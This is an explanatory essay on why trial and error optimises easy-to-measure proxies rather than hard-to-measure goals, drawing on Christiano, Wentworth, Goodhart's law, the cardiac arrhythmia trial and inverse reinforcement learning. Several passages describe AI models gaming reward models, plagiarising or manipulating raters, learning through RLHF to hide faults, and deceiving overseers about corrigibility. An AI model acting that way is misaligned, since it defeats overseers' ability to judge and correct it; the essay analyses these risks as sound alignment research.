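# Easy-to-measure proxies and hard-to-measure goals: why trial and error cannot determine what we want

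## Goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not

Only some goals have a quick test of success. This matters in artificial intelligence because current systems learn largely from scores on their own attempts, so they can learn little about a goal that nobody can score. Paul Christiano, an American researcher on AI alignment (the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want), illustrated the difference in March 2019 with an example about a voter called Bob and a candidate called Alice.

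*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two ways to get Bob to vote for Alice. The persuader can try many strategies and see which ones work, or can build a good predictive model of Bob's behaviour and search for actions that should lead him to vote for her. A campaign trying to persuade a million voters can use the first method by sending out ten versions of a message, counting the votes each one brings in, and writing ten variations on the best one.

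Now suppose the aim is to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, which for Christiano means whether his vote would ultimately help create the kind of society Bob wants. Whichever way Bob votes, his choice is no evidence that the help was good. He may say that he found the conversation useful, but he might also say so after being skilfully manipulated. The vote's effects on society appear years later, mixed up with the effects of everything else that happened in between, and Bob never sees the society he would have had if he had voted the other way. Christiano concluded that this kind of help "can't be done by trial and error" and that the helper has to understand what they are doing and why it will yield good outcomes. People still need data to improve over time, he wrote, but they also need to understand how to update on it.

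Bob's case belongs to a list of five pairs, each made up of an easily measured goal and a harder one. One pair contrasts persuading a person with helping that person find out what is true. A persuader can count changed minds, but the count is the same whether the new beliefs are true or false. Christiano thanked Wei Dai, a regular contributor to the online forum LessWrong, for making this example crisp. Dai had noticed that someone who wants to manipulate a person's values can simply check whether the person has accepted the new ones, while a defender has no comparable way to tell manipulation from useful information.

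Reducing a person's feeling of uncertainty is likewise easier to measure than increasing their knowledge, because people can report how sure they feel. But a confident wrong answer reassures them as much as a right one. Reported life satisfaction, the proxy for a good life, is a number on a survey. It omits anything that makes a life better without changing the person's answer, and it can rise because people have started to use the scale differently. Police forces count the crimes that victims report and officers write down, a total that falls when there is less crime but also when victims stop calling. Christiano's remaining pair is wealth on paper and effective control over resources. A statement of assets shows their value but not whether the owner can use them to achieve anything. He imagined investors who own shares in ever more profitable companies, but whose advisers manipulate them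 into thinking that their money has had an impact.

### How a score enters training

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that people use in place of a goal when they choose between options or train a machine. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by Neth, gives everyday examples such as test scores for education, step count for health, gross domestic product for welfare, and citation counts for good research. Each is somewhat connected to what people care about but captures only part of it. *Trial and error*, which engineers also call iterative design, means producing variants, scoring each one, keeping the best and repeating. It requires a *signal*, the score or observation that decides which variant did better. In the campaign to win Bob's vote, the signal is the vote.

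Machine learning fits this description closely. A reader asked Christiano why AI should worsen a failing that human organisations already have. He replied that "ML" mostly refers to a few technologies that either "try a bunch of things and do more of what works" or consider many things and do the one that is predicted to work. The persuader used the same two methods on Bob. Christiano added that he was describing what he thought was most likely to go wrong, and that AI need not have a comparative advantage at easy-to-measure goals.

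For many tasks no automatic score exists, so developers ask people for one. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people are predicted to rate highly. Developers commonly use it to turn a language model, a program that has learned to predict the next word of a text, into a helpful assistant. Suppose developers want a model to write good short stories. The model writes two stories from the same prompt, and a human rater gives one of them 4 out of 10 and the other 7. Rating every story used in training would take people too long, so the developers collect thousands of ratings and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict them. The story-writing model then writes a new story, and the reward model predicts a rating of 6. If that is better than the model's usual score, the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to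 make similar stories more likely, and if it is worse, less likely. The developers repeat this training step many times.

The rating replaces the quality of the story, and the reward model's prediction replaces the rating. Quality then affects training only as far as it affects the predicted rating.

A bad story can get a high score in several ways. Future of Life Institute's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* covers the same task and lists plagiarism among them, since copying a text can be easier than detecting the copy, which often requires searching many sources. If a copied story scores 9, the next training step makes copying more likely, even though the rater gave an honest opinion and the algorithm worked correctly. A system much smarter than the rater might also manipulate or coerce the rater into giving a high score, though this is much more speculative than plagiarism.

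### Earlier versions of the idea

Christiano wrote that none of the concerns in his essay were novel, and social scientists had described much of the problem in the 1970s. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) quote this wording in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* and note that later writers have stretched it. Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Manheim and Garrabrant focus on over-optimisation, in which people use a metric to improve a system and keep using it after further gains in the metric stop helping.

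The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar view through his work on evaluating government programmes. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976, reprinted 2011) offers two "pessimistic laws": the more decision-makers rely on a quantitative social indicator, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. His clearest case comes from Texarkana, where schools hired contractors to teach undereducated children and tied their pay to each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. Campbell thought achievement tests may well be valuable indicators when teachers aim at general competence, but that they lose this value when the scores become the goal.

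Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. In one example, officials judged police departments by the share of crimes they solved, so a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed.

At about the same time, Steven Kerr, a management scholar, collected cases in which organisations reward one thing while hoping for another. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of his 1975 article, describes an American insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately. The company tracked returned cheques and letters of complaint. These revealed few overpayments, because policyholders who received too little complained loudly, while those who received too much often kept quiet. New staff soon learned the office rule: "When in doubt, pay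 it out!" Kerr blamed, among other things, managers' fascination with an "objective" criterion, but he allowed that simple numerical standards may succeed in highly predictable areas of work.

The employees and contractors in these stories had a motive to exploit the measure, but machine learning can exploit one even when nobody involved wants to cheat. A procedure that generates a very large number of variants and keeps the top scorers will find the equivalent of overpaying claims if overpaying scores well. It also tries far more variants than people could. This is why Christiano expected machine learning to widen a gap that institutions already had. *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) later restated the argument step by step, from the premise that easy-to-measure goals are already easier to pursue to the premise that machine learning is better at pursuing them than at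 pursuing hard-to-measure goals.

### The slow loss of control

Christiano feared that this kind of search would become more powerful than human deliberation. He wrote that people can still steer events by thinking and talking about the future they want. As automated search improves, they will try to direct it with proxies, such as profit as a measure of the value that companies deliver, or complaints and a reported sense of security as measures of the quality of policing. The proxies then stop tracking the goals, as companies profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and police forces suppress complaints and hide their failures. For a while people notice, improve the proxies and add restrictions. But the system eventually becomes so complex that human reasoning can't fix it. The repairs then need trial and error too, which again optimizes for something easy to measure. Popular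 reform movements lack direction, and a state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Educated people disagree about whether anything is wrong, since for some time everyone really is getting richer. A consensus that things have gone wrong may never form. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper", and described it alongside a separate danger, sudden breakdown caused by AI systems that seek influence for themselves.

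Christiano's essay described what failure would look like if it came, but he thought success was more likely. In the discussion below the essay, he said his median outcome was that people solve intent alignment, meaning AI that tries to do what its users want, well enough to avoid catastrophe. In a December 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he guessed that a failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. He also conceded to one critic, Carl Shulman, that the essay was misleading about pace. He expected AI capable of catastrophe to appear only shortly before a period of extremely rapid technological change, so the whole slow decline might look quite brief to an onlooker.

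### Two claims about trial and error

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, took up the argument in his August 2022 essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. He added that in AI alignment, working out what people want is a central problem that iterative design does not solve. Together, the two essays contain two claims that are easy to confuse because the same examples illustrate both.

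One is the claim that trial and error improves the proxy and not the goal. It presupposes that there is a goal and that somebody could in principle say whether a given result met it. The insurance company knew what an accurate payment was, but complaints recorded only some of the inaccurate ones. An investigator can test the claim in a case with an independent record of whether the goal was met (researchers call this *ground truth*), by improving the proxy and checking whether results also get closer to the goal. Sometimes they will. In chess the score and the goal coincide, and trial and error has produced programs that beat every human player. So the claim cannot be true of every measure, and whether it holds depends heavily on how good the proxy is and how strongly the search optimizes it. It also depends on how a system gets its abilities. *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic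 AI* objects that a system with a detailed understanding of the world need not work by trial and error, even if its training did.

The other claim is that we cannot discover what the goal is by trial and error. Suppose that Bob had a perfect record of what each possible vote would lead to over the next fifty years. He would no longer need to measure consequences, but he would still have to decide which of those societies he wanted. Trial and error keeps the variant that does best by a standard we have to supply. Running it longer produces a variant that does better by that standard, but doesn't show whether the standard was the right one. Better measurement does not solve this problem, although a count of overpayments would have helped the insurer with his.

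One objection is that people often learn what they want by trying things. Someone who takes a job and hates it has learned something about their own goals that they hadn't learned by reflection. Whether this counts against the claim depends on whether they learned it from the trial itself or from a judgement about the trial that they had to supply themselves.

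## Why trial and error fails without a signal of success

Christiano and Wentworth argued mostly through examples. The reasoning that the examples share runs in five steps.

1. Trial and error keeps the variants that score best, so it moves a system towards higher scores.
2. For some goals, no score arrives in time that is independent of the thing people are optimising.
3. For those goals, trial and error raises whatever score people use instead, whether or not results get closer to the goal.
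4. People can repair the score, but first somebody has to judge that a high-scoring result was bad, and that takes a view of what they wanted.
5. If trial and error has also shaped that judgement, then the judgement has a score of its own, and the problem returns one level up.

"Independent" in step 2 means that only getting closer to the goal can improve the score. Survival is an independent signal of whether a heart drug works, because the drug can't cause a dead patient to be recorded as alive. A customer rating is less independent, because a shop assistant can raise it by begging for five stars.

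Step 5 is the hardest to picture. Suppose the directors of a hotel chain suspect that their guest ratings are misleading. They try several consulting firms, each with its own replacement measure, and keep the firm whose reports they find most convincing. They picked the new measure for being convincing, so they still don't know whether it is accurate. The regress stops when someone has a reason, independent of such a contest, to prefer one measure. A director who once cleaned rooms, for example, may know what a neglected one looks like. The five steps are therefore compatible with repairing a bad measure, as long as someone's judgement is good enough to guide the repair.

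Christiano accepted the objection that a trained system may not need trial and error itself. But he replied that the people choosing the system still need it, because they don't understand what the system is doing internally and can only keep the systems whose results look good.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, pressed Christiano on step 2. Training needs an enormous number of scores, so each one has to take little effort to produce. People check whether a finished system did a good job far less often, so they can put much more effort into each check. Ngo imagined whole academic disciplines studying the most powerful systems for years. A system that never trained on such thorough checks would have had little practice at gaming them. Christiano agreed that there would be a gap but expected a smaller one. He thought developers could collect perhaps 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans,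 and would keep adjusting the training until systems did well on the thorough checks too.

He asked Ngo to imagine that training used people's verdicts after a week, a slower check used their verdicts after a year, and what they cared about was the verdict after a century. Even then, he saw a significant chance of getting systems that work for a year but not indefinitely. He also worried that nobody could compare training methods by their results, since systems that had learned the wrong thing would also look good over long periods.

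### Four ways in which the signal goes missing

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth wrote that in most technical fields "we try designs, see what goes wrong, and iterate until it ...". In his examples, people don't see what goes wrong, or see it too late. The reasons and remedies differ between examples.

Sometimes the signal comes too late. Refiners began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s to stop engines from knocking, and drivers could hear straight away that it worked. The lead also slowly poisoned whole populations, but this gave no such immediate sign. Time does reveal this kind of harm, and governments eventually banned leaded petrol, but only after decades of exposure. More engine tests would not have revealed the poisoning. One of Wentworth's readers objected that the inventors knew lead was harmful and sold it for profit. If so, some of the delay came from people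 choosing to ignore the harm.

In other cases the process hides the signal. Wentworth imagined a software executive who is worried about errors and pays developers for every change that reduces the number of error messages on his dashboard. The developers fix some bugs, but they also stop the program from reporting some of the problems it detects. Nobody repairs these hidden problems, so the customers' experience is no better and probably gets worse over time. Wentworth thinks RLHF similarly removes some faults and teaches the model to make the rest harder for raters to notice.

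Another year of dashboard data would only make the executive more confident. He needs a different kind of data, from a source his developers can't edit, such as calls to the help desk. Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* gives a real example. Volkswagen programmed engines to switch on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests, so more laboratory tests would have produced more clean results. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxides. The essay's guess is that independent tests under road conditions helped regulators find out.

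A signal can also be missing because nobody asks for it. In Wentworth's example, someone asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that people can build in a garage. The design works, he shares the plans online, and the world gets clean power. He never thinks to ask whether someone could easily turn the generator into a bomb, though the model would have told him that they could. Further tests of the generator's output would not have prompted the question, and he would eventually learn the answer when a bomb exploded.

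Wentworth told a reader that having the model suggest the questions gains little for someone who can't check the answers. He added that trial and error requires being able to recover from mistakes, and that acting even once on malicious advice from an AI could do damage that later rounds can't repair.

Finally, the goal itself may be unsettled. Bob, for example, may not have decided what kind of society he wants his vote to help create. More data or time would not settle that for him, though living through the result might change his mind.

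### A signal that arrived in time

In one well-documented medical case, trial and error improved a proxy while patients died, and researchers found this out. Doctors in the 1980s knew that heart attack survivors were more likely to die if their hearts produced many premature beats. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989), an editorial by a Cleveland Clinic cardiologist, says this link held even after allowing for how well the heart pumped. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the premature beats. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved both for certain arrhythmias, the manufacturers promoted them heavily, and doctors were also using them widely to suppress benign premature beats.

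Doctors used a reduction in extra heartbeats as a proxy for a lower risk of sudden death. This was convenient because a portable recorder could count the beats while the patient went about the day. A doctor could prescribe a drug, check the recording, and adjust the drug or dose until the extra beats were gone. Doctors were using trial and error in good faith, with a fast, accurate signal.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing arrhythmia in heart-attack survivors also kept them alive. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) describes two phases. Doctors first tried to suppress the arrhythmia of 2,309 survivors with encainide, flecainide or moricizine, and succeeded in 1,727 (75%). The investigators then randomly assigned these responders to the active drug or a placebo and followed them for ten months on average.

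| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and nonfatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

Patients on the two drugs died at 2.5 times the rate of those on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), or about 46 extra deaths per thousand people treated. Recordings had shown fewer extra beats in all 730 patients on the drugs, because this was a condition for entering the second phase. Further trial and error based on the recordings would therefore have led doctors to keep the same drugs.

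Manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking encainide or flecainide when the news broke, though many had other heart conditions, so the trial's death rate may not apply to them. *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (Pratt and Moye, 1990) reports that company records on more than 3,000 patients had shown no sign of the danger. The trial was much smaller but had a placebo group for comparison. Patients who have just had a heart attack sometimes die whatever their doctor does. At the trial's rates, a doctor with twenty such patients would lose one or two of them in ten months on the drugs and perhaps one without them, a difference too small to notice in a single practice.

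The final analysis showed similar results. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. Nonfatal problems such as fainting, new heart failure and the need for a pacemaker were equally common in both groups, so researchers who had counted only those would have missed the harm. Moricizine, which had shown no significant excess of deaths at first, went into a second trial. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a later account of both studies, reports that the investigators also ended that trial early, after too many cardiac deaths in the first two weeks of treatment. Maloney noted that beta blockers, an older class of heart drug, did improve survival in patients like these, apparently for reasons unrelated to extra beats. Researchers who looked only at the heart recordings might have judged beta blockers the worse treatment.

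The trial worked because it had several things Bob lacks. Everyone agreed that the goal was to keep patients alive. Deaths came soon enough to count, and the drugs could not hide them. A safety board independent of the investigators and the manufacturers reviewed the figures while the trial was running.

The trial also helps to explain what Christiano meant when he wrote that people need data but must understand how to update on it. Cardiologists had plenty of accurate recordings. They saw extra beats disappear and concluded that the risk of death had fallen, when for these patients it had risen. People who understood why a comparison group matters and what the treatment was for corrected the mistake by gathering more data.

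Understanding is also needed to decide which patients the result applies to. Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026), in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, call the trial's findings "indisputable" but think doctors have applied them to patients very different from those studied. Almost four in five of the trial's patients had joined within 30 days of their heart attack, and many probably still had heart muscle that was short of blood. Flecainide slows electrical signals, which can help to set off a dangerous rhythm in such tissue. The risk may be much lower in stable patients with good heart function. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* cites a cohort of 3,445 people on drugs of this class with no excess mortality overall, though those with obstructed coronary arteries did markedly worse than similar patients on another drug. It describes the newer evidence as a reason for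 further studies but not yet for a change in practice, because most of it is observational rather than from randomised trials.

Philosophers of medicine disagree about what the case shows. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes the usual reading, Howick's, that counting outcomes is more reliable than reasoning from biological mechanism. Holman replies that the drug companies' financial interests had distorted the evidence, so the case can't settle which kind of evidence deserves more trust. Christiano's remark doesn't depend on who is right. Researchers could learn that the mechanism was wrong only by counting deaths, but they still need some account of the mechanism to tell which other patients the count applies to.

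### Dantzig's diet and other objections

Perhaps people notice when a powerful method is solving the wrong problem. A critic of Christiano's essay, writing at the end of 2019, recalled the mathematician George Dantzig, who in the late 1940s invented the simplex algorithm, a practical way of finding the best solution to a large class of planning problems. Dantzig used it to plan his own diet and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer printed. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds he gave up and ate sensibly. The critic argued that computers didn't make anyone forget about love or justice, and that people experiment with each new tool, find out where it stops being useful and rarely do large-scale harm in the process.

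Dantzig was unusually well placed to judge his menus. He could see that the vinegar was absurd without drinking it, and nobody had been adjusting the menus to win his approval. Each repair came from something he already knew about food (step 4 of the argument), yet the repairs still never produced a diet he would eat. One reader replied to the critic that early algorithms only made recommendations, which people could ignore, while newer systems act on their own and may do unexpected things before anyone realises. Another thought that Christiano's story applies only once AI is responsible for most of the economy, perhaps more than 90% of it, and that this has no precedent.

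The critic also asked for evidence, since machine learning was already widely used in 2019 and the decline Christiano described was supposed to appear gradually. One reader replied that AI still had very little economic impact, and suggested that unfair automated decisions were an early sign because fairness has no simple measure. Another quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who blamed social media algorithms for making users more extreme because extreme users are easier to predict, but the same reader added that Facebook had reportedly changed its system. These replies offered little evidence, so on the evidence in that discussion, the critic had the stronger case.

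The third complaint was that measurability is an arbitrary thing to worry about, since deep learning was also bad at cause and effect and at tasks with little data, and one could tell a story of decline about any of these weaknesses. A country's economic output, for example, yields a few hundred data points at most, so AI might advance the study of individual markets and leave the study of whole economies behind. A reader answered that deep learning would probably overcome the other weaknesses in time. A shortage of data is also easier to notice, because the model usually performs badly. A model trained on the wrong measure performs well by that measure, so its users have less reason to look for a fault.

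Dave Lindbergh, commenting on Wentworth's essay, objected that society already has remedies for organisations that become too dysfunctional. Companies go out of business, governments lose elections, and the people in them move to healthier organisations. Citizens leave badly run places, as East Germans did in 1989, and the law intervenes when behaviour becomes perverse enough. He thought these remedies came from trial and error over long periods and worked pretty well.

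Trial and error works where people can tell that something is wrong. Customers leave a company when they notice that its product is bad, so competition removes companies whose faults customers can see. The software executive's company might lose business once its program fails often enough, but an investor whose adviser has persuaded him that all is well has no reason to leave. Lindbergh partly allowed for this, since he expected every increase in manipulation to drive some investors away, but that depends on some of them noticing the manipulation. Another reader doubted that the remedy would carry over to AI, because the people in an organisation have many different goals and a single AI system may not.

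Even visible faults can persist under competition. Clarke describes police departments that rely on cheap predictive algorithms despite their bias against people of colour. A chief who gave them up would probably see reported crime rise, which could end his career, so he may keep them even if he knows they are biased. Companies can also resist regulation. Clarke says that Facebook was well aware of the problems with user data and misinformation, and spent $17 million on lobbying in 2019 as regulators tried to introduce new rules.

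Ngo thought the pressure to chase numbers was weaker than this suggests. He pointed out that politicians ignore most of economists' advice on raising economic output. Christiano answered that earning money, gaining users and surviving are also easily measured goals, and that firms are good at pursuing them partly because short-term results lead to long-term ones. He thought non-profits with a bottom-line number also seemed better at pursuing what that number measures.

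### How many tries, and how well they work

Wentworth's list of reasons why iterative design might fail began with a sudden jump in AI abilities, after which the first design has to be right. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggested that the real problem is irreversible catastrophe, and Wentworth agreed with his reasoning. Trial and error may well find a solution eventually, if one exists, but it isn't guaranteed to find one within a given number of tries. A very sudden jump allows no tries, while gradual progress allows some, though competition between developers may keep the number small. The task also changes as the systems become more capable, so the tries aren't all at the same problem.

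Byrnes's version makes it easier to tell when a late signal is fatal. Lead poisoning took decades to recognise, but there were still people to protect once it was. A signal that takes ten years is good enough if people can withstand being wrong for that long. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* makes a similar point about cars. Manufacturers crash them on purpose in tests that predict real crashes fairly well, and if a fault gets through, the worst result tends to be a handful of accidents and a recall.

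Ngo objected that Wentworth had drawn a false dichotomy between worlds where iterative design works, in which humanity probably survives anyway, and worlds where it fails, in which extra work on RLHF doesn't help. Ngo argued that RLHF fixes some problems and hides others, and that how well iteration works is a matter of degree. If survival depends on iteration working well enough, better techniques might improve it to that point. They might also expose failures early enough for researchers to invent something better.

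Wentworth replied that companies already iterate without help from alignment researchers. Customers complain, engineers fix the bugs, and AI companies train away the faults they find. Extra research on RLHF would matter only if this ordinary process fell just short and the research made up the difference, and he considered such cases rare enough to ignore. This is an estimate, and he gave no measurements to support it. Ngo's objection therefore still holds logically, because nothing in the five steps requires a signal to be wholly present or absent, and a partly independent signal should allow some progress before people start to exploit its faults.

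In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, alignment researcher Max Harms tries to imagine trial and error succeeding. His goal is an AI that is *corrigible*, meaning it helps people correct it or shut it down. His scenario starts with a system that already behaves this way in familiar situations. The system is roughly as capable as a person, runs in thousands of copies and thinks in readable text. A very cautious team watches it, searches it for hidden schemes and answers to one wise overseer.

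Harms calls the plan reckless and doesn't recommend it. He and Wentworth agree that it would probably fail, but they disagree about whether anyone can know that it would. Harms put the chance of ruin at 25% from a sudden jump in ability, 50% from deception, and 70% from confusion about what corrigibility is. He described these estimates as thinking out loud. If the risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. The largest risk is not knowing exactly what to aim for, and he hoped philosophers could help with it by studying the AI's arguments after other programs had paraphrased them, which might remove some of the persuasion.

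He also expected an almost-corrigible AI to help people make it more corrigible, so that small mistakes would shrink over successive versions. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* disputes this. Each correction needs someone who can tell a more corrigible system from one that only seems so, and Wentworth doubted that anyone could. He replied that training can reward an AI for text that sounds like an honest search of its own mind for faults, but not for the search itself. He added that when people observe something easy as a stand-in for something hard, they misunderstand how the two are related so often that they are as likely to update in the wrong direction as in the right one. He thought they should ignore the easy observation altogether.

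That advice goes too far. The cardiologists of the 1980s did update in the wrong direction, as Wentworth would predict, but the remedy was to count deaths instead. Harms had asked whether many other fields make progress despite equally nasty problems. Wentworth answered that they mostly don't. He said that some fields avoid the difficulty, for example because enough of their customers can recognise a fault, and that most of the others stand still or fake their progress. Neither patients on flecainide nor their doctors could recognise the fault in the treatment. Medicine made progress in this case because researchers built a signal that the market had not supplied. They could build it because death is easy to recognise, and nobody has named an equally recognisable outcome for corrigibility.

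### How strong a conclusion

Christiano and Wentworth use the same argument to reach very different levels of confidence. In the discussion below his essay, Wentworth gave a probability close to 1 that relying on iterative design would fail to align human-level AI, citing the passages he had quoted from Christiano among his main reasons. Ngo found it odd to support near-certainty by quoting someone who considers the effect far less important.

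Christiano wrote that some tasks can't be done by trial and error, but he was much less sure that AI development would go wrong as a result. In his exchange with Ngo, he discussed the chance that a trained system picks up the intended motive, such as being helpful, when nobody can score that motive directly. He was willing to argue against pessimists that the chance is at least 25% or 50% if people really try, and against optimists that it is at most 50% or 75%. He considered it a wide-open empirical question whether systems that do well over short periods go on to do well over long ones.

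Wentworth estimated what happens if people rely on iteration, while Christiano's range also allows for anything else they might try, so their numbers would still differ somewhat even if they agreed about trial and error. They do disagree about how much a system can learn beyond what it was scored on in training. Wentworth expects such learning to help little, and Christiano thinks it could go either way.

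## What choices and experience can reveal about what people want

A system could learn a goal that nobody can score by inferring it from how people behave. People buy things, vote, complain, apologise and change their minds, and a computer can record most of it. Researchers call this method *inverse reinforcement learning*, or goal inference. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a *reward function*, a rule that gives a number to each action in each situation, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. The inverse method starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. If it worked in general, Bob would not have to say what kind of society he wants, because the system could infer it from his past choices.

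### One behaviour and many goals

A man who eats cake every night may want cake, or he may want to be healthy and keep failing. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain such behavior with two parts. The reward function R represents what the man wants. The planner p turns his wants into actions, and includes his foresight, habits, forgetfulness and weakness of will. Together they produce his policy π, which is what he would do in every situation, so p(R) = π. An observer sees the policy and has to infer the reward function from it.

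| What he wants | How he acts on it | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|
| Cake | Gets what he wants | Buy more cake |
| Health | Gives in every evening | Keep cake out of the house |
| To avoid cake | Always picks the worst option for himself | Keep cake out of the house |
| Nothing in particular | Eats cake out of habit | Nothing |

He eats the same cake in every row, but the helper's instructions differ. Suppose he buys a fridge with a timer and locks it every morning until the next day. Most people would conclude that he wants to be healthy, but the lock fits equally with his wanting cake and being irrational in the mornings, when he worries too much about his weight. Somebody has to decide which of his two moods is the mistake. People usually trust the calm decision made in advance, yet for someone with an eating disorder, locking the fridge may be a symptom of the disorder.

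Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the difficulty is general. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward and output the behaviour. They assume that the observer already knows the policy perfectly, so watching for longer can't help.

Nobody would take most of these planners seriously, and scientists have a standard way to dismiss such explanations, which is to prefer the simplest one that fits (Occam's razor). Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes down the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce π, since running the planner on the reward gives π. So no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for π itself. Three absurd pairs come very close to that minimum:

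- a planner that always outputs π, with a reward of zero for everything, so that the man wants nothing;
- a planner that takes the best immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the man in fact does and 0 for anything else, so that he never makes a mistake;
- a planner that takes the worst immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever he does and 0 for anything else, so that he makes nothing but mistakes.

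We also cannot use simplicity to distinguish a goal from its opposite. The reversed planner −p does with any reward what p would do with the negative of that reward, so −p applied to −R gives p(R), which is π again. The two reversals add very little to the program's length. The explanation that a man wants health and often fails at it is therefore about as simple as the explanation that he wants illness and fails through the reverse of those mistakes.

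A description that people would accept needs much more detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner has to include the size of each such bias. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with qualitative support, that this information goes beyond what π contains, which would make the sensible pair longer than the absurd ones.

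The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. The shortest program for a person's behaviour may store the true planner and the true reward and run the planner on the reward. The sensible pair would then be about as short as the absurd ones, but the helper still could not use length to pick it out.

A second objection is that the same reasoning would undermine Occam's razor in physics, since a physical theory and a suitably reversed version of it can also make identical predictions. The choice between those theories has no practical consequences, because an engineer uses only the predictions. But a helper uses the reward itself, and a reward and its negative call for opposite actions. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* makes a similar distinction between treating people as having beliefs and desires in order to predict what they will do, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett recommended,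 and attributing preferences to them in order to satisfy those preferences. Predicting people's behavior well does not guarantee satisfying their preferences.

People infer each other's goals every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* because they concern which goals are plausible and what counts as reasonable behaviour. One example would be that sincere regret the next morning is evidence of a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a system given a few such assumptions could infer the rest from data.

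Christiano made a related point without the mathematics in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He gave the observer unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, and asked for any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He considered even this "easy" problem wide open. A system that only has to match an expert can copy the expert, and it does so better with a more accurate model. A system that has to do better than the expert must know which parts of the expert's behaviour to discard. Accuracy doesn't help with that, since a perfectly accurate model of a chess beginner plays like a beginner. Asking what the brain is really optimising doesn't help either. Christiano thought the most likely principled answer was "reproductive success", which isn't what anyone means by the question. He suspected that cognitive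 scientists might one day conclude that the question was not well defined.

### What more data can settle

Christiano acknowledged that goal inference works in narrow domains where people behave roughly rationally, such as driving from one place to another. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a Google Maps system that learned from 110 million trips how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. Most drivers know where they want to go and can get there competently, so a simple assumption about how they plan is close to the truth.

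Even a perfectly rational driver's choices don't fully reveal what she wants. Suppose she turns left at the church every morning. She may like the place the road leads to, or she may just like turning left there. Both rewards predict the same drive until the council reroutes the road, and then they predict different ones. If a driver faces ten situations with three options in each, the reward function contains thirty unknown numbers. The frequencies of her choices supply only twenty independent numbers, because the three frequencies in each situation must add up to one. Rawat and Rust explain that economists usually fill this gap by assuming the value of one option in each situation. If the assumption is wrong, the model still fits her past behaviour perfectly but may mispredict what she does when the roads change.

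Deliberately changing a person's environment can supply missing facts about what they want. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) studied an observer who chooses which environments to put the person in. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that watching someone pursue the same reward in two environments determines that reward up to an added constant, if the environments respond differently enough to the same actions. The constant doesn't affect what the person should do. In one class of problems, watching two agents who share a reward but discount the future at different rates is also enough.

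These results assume that the planner is known. The cake eater's goal was ambiguous because the planner was unknown too, and every rival pair of planner and goal can fit what is observed in each new environment. In a study of professional tennis players that Rawat and Rust cite, the researchers instead assumed the players' goal, winning the game, which let them work out what servers believed about their chances with each serve.

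A roughly correct planner may not be good enough. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that, in the three models of behaviour researchers use most, small errors about how the world responds to actions, or about how much the person discounts the future, can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. The standard models assume that people discount the future at a steady rate, but much psychological research finds that they give extra weight to the present, as the cake eater may do in the evening. These results describe the worst case, so a typical error may do less harm. Skalse and Abate also cite an experimental study in which bad models of behaviour caused large errors and better models reduced them.

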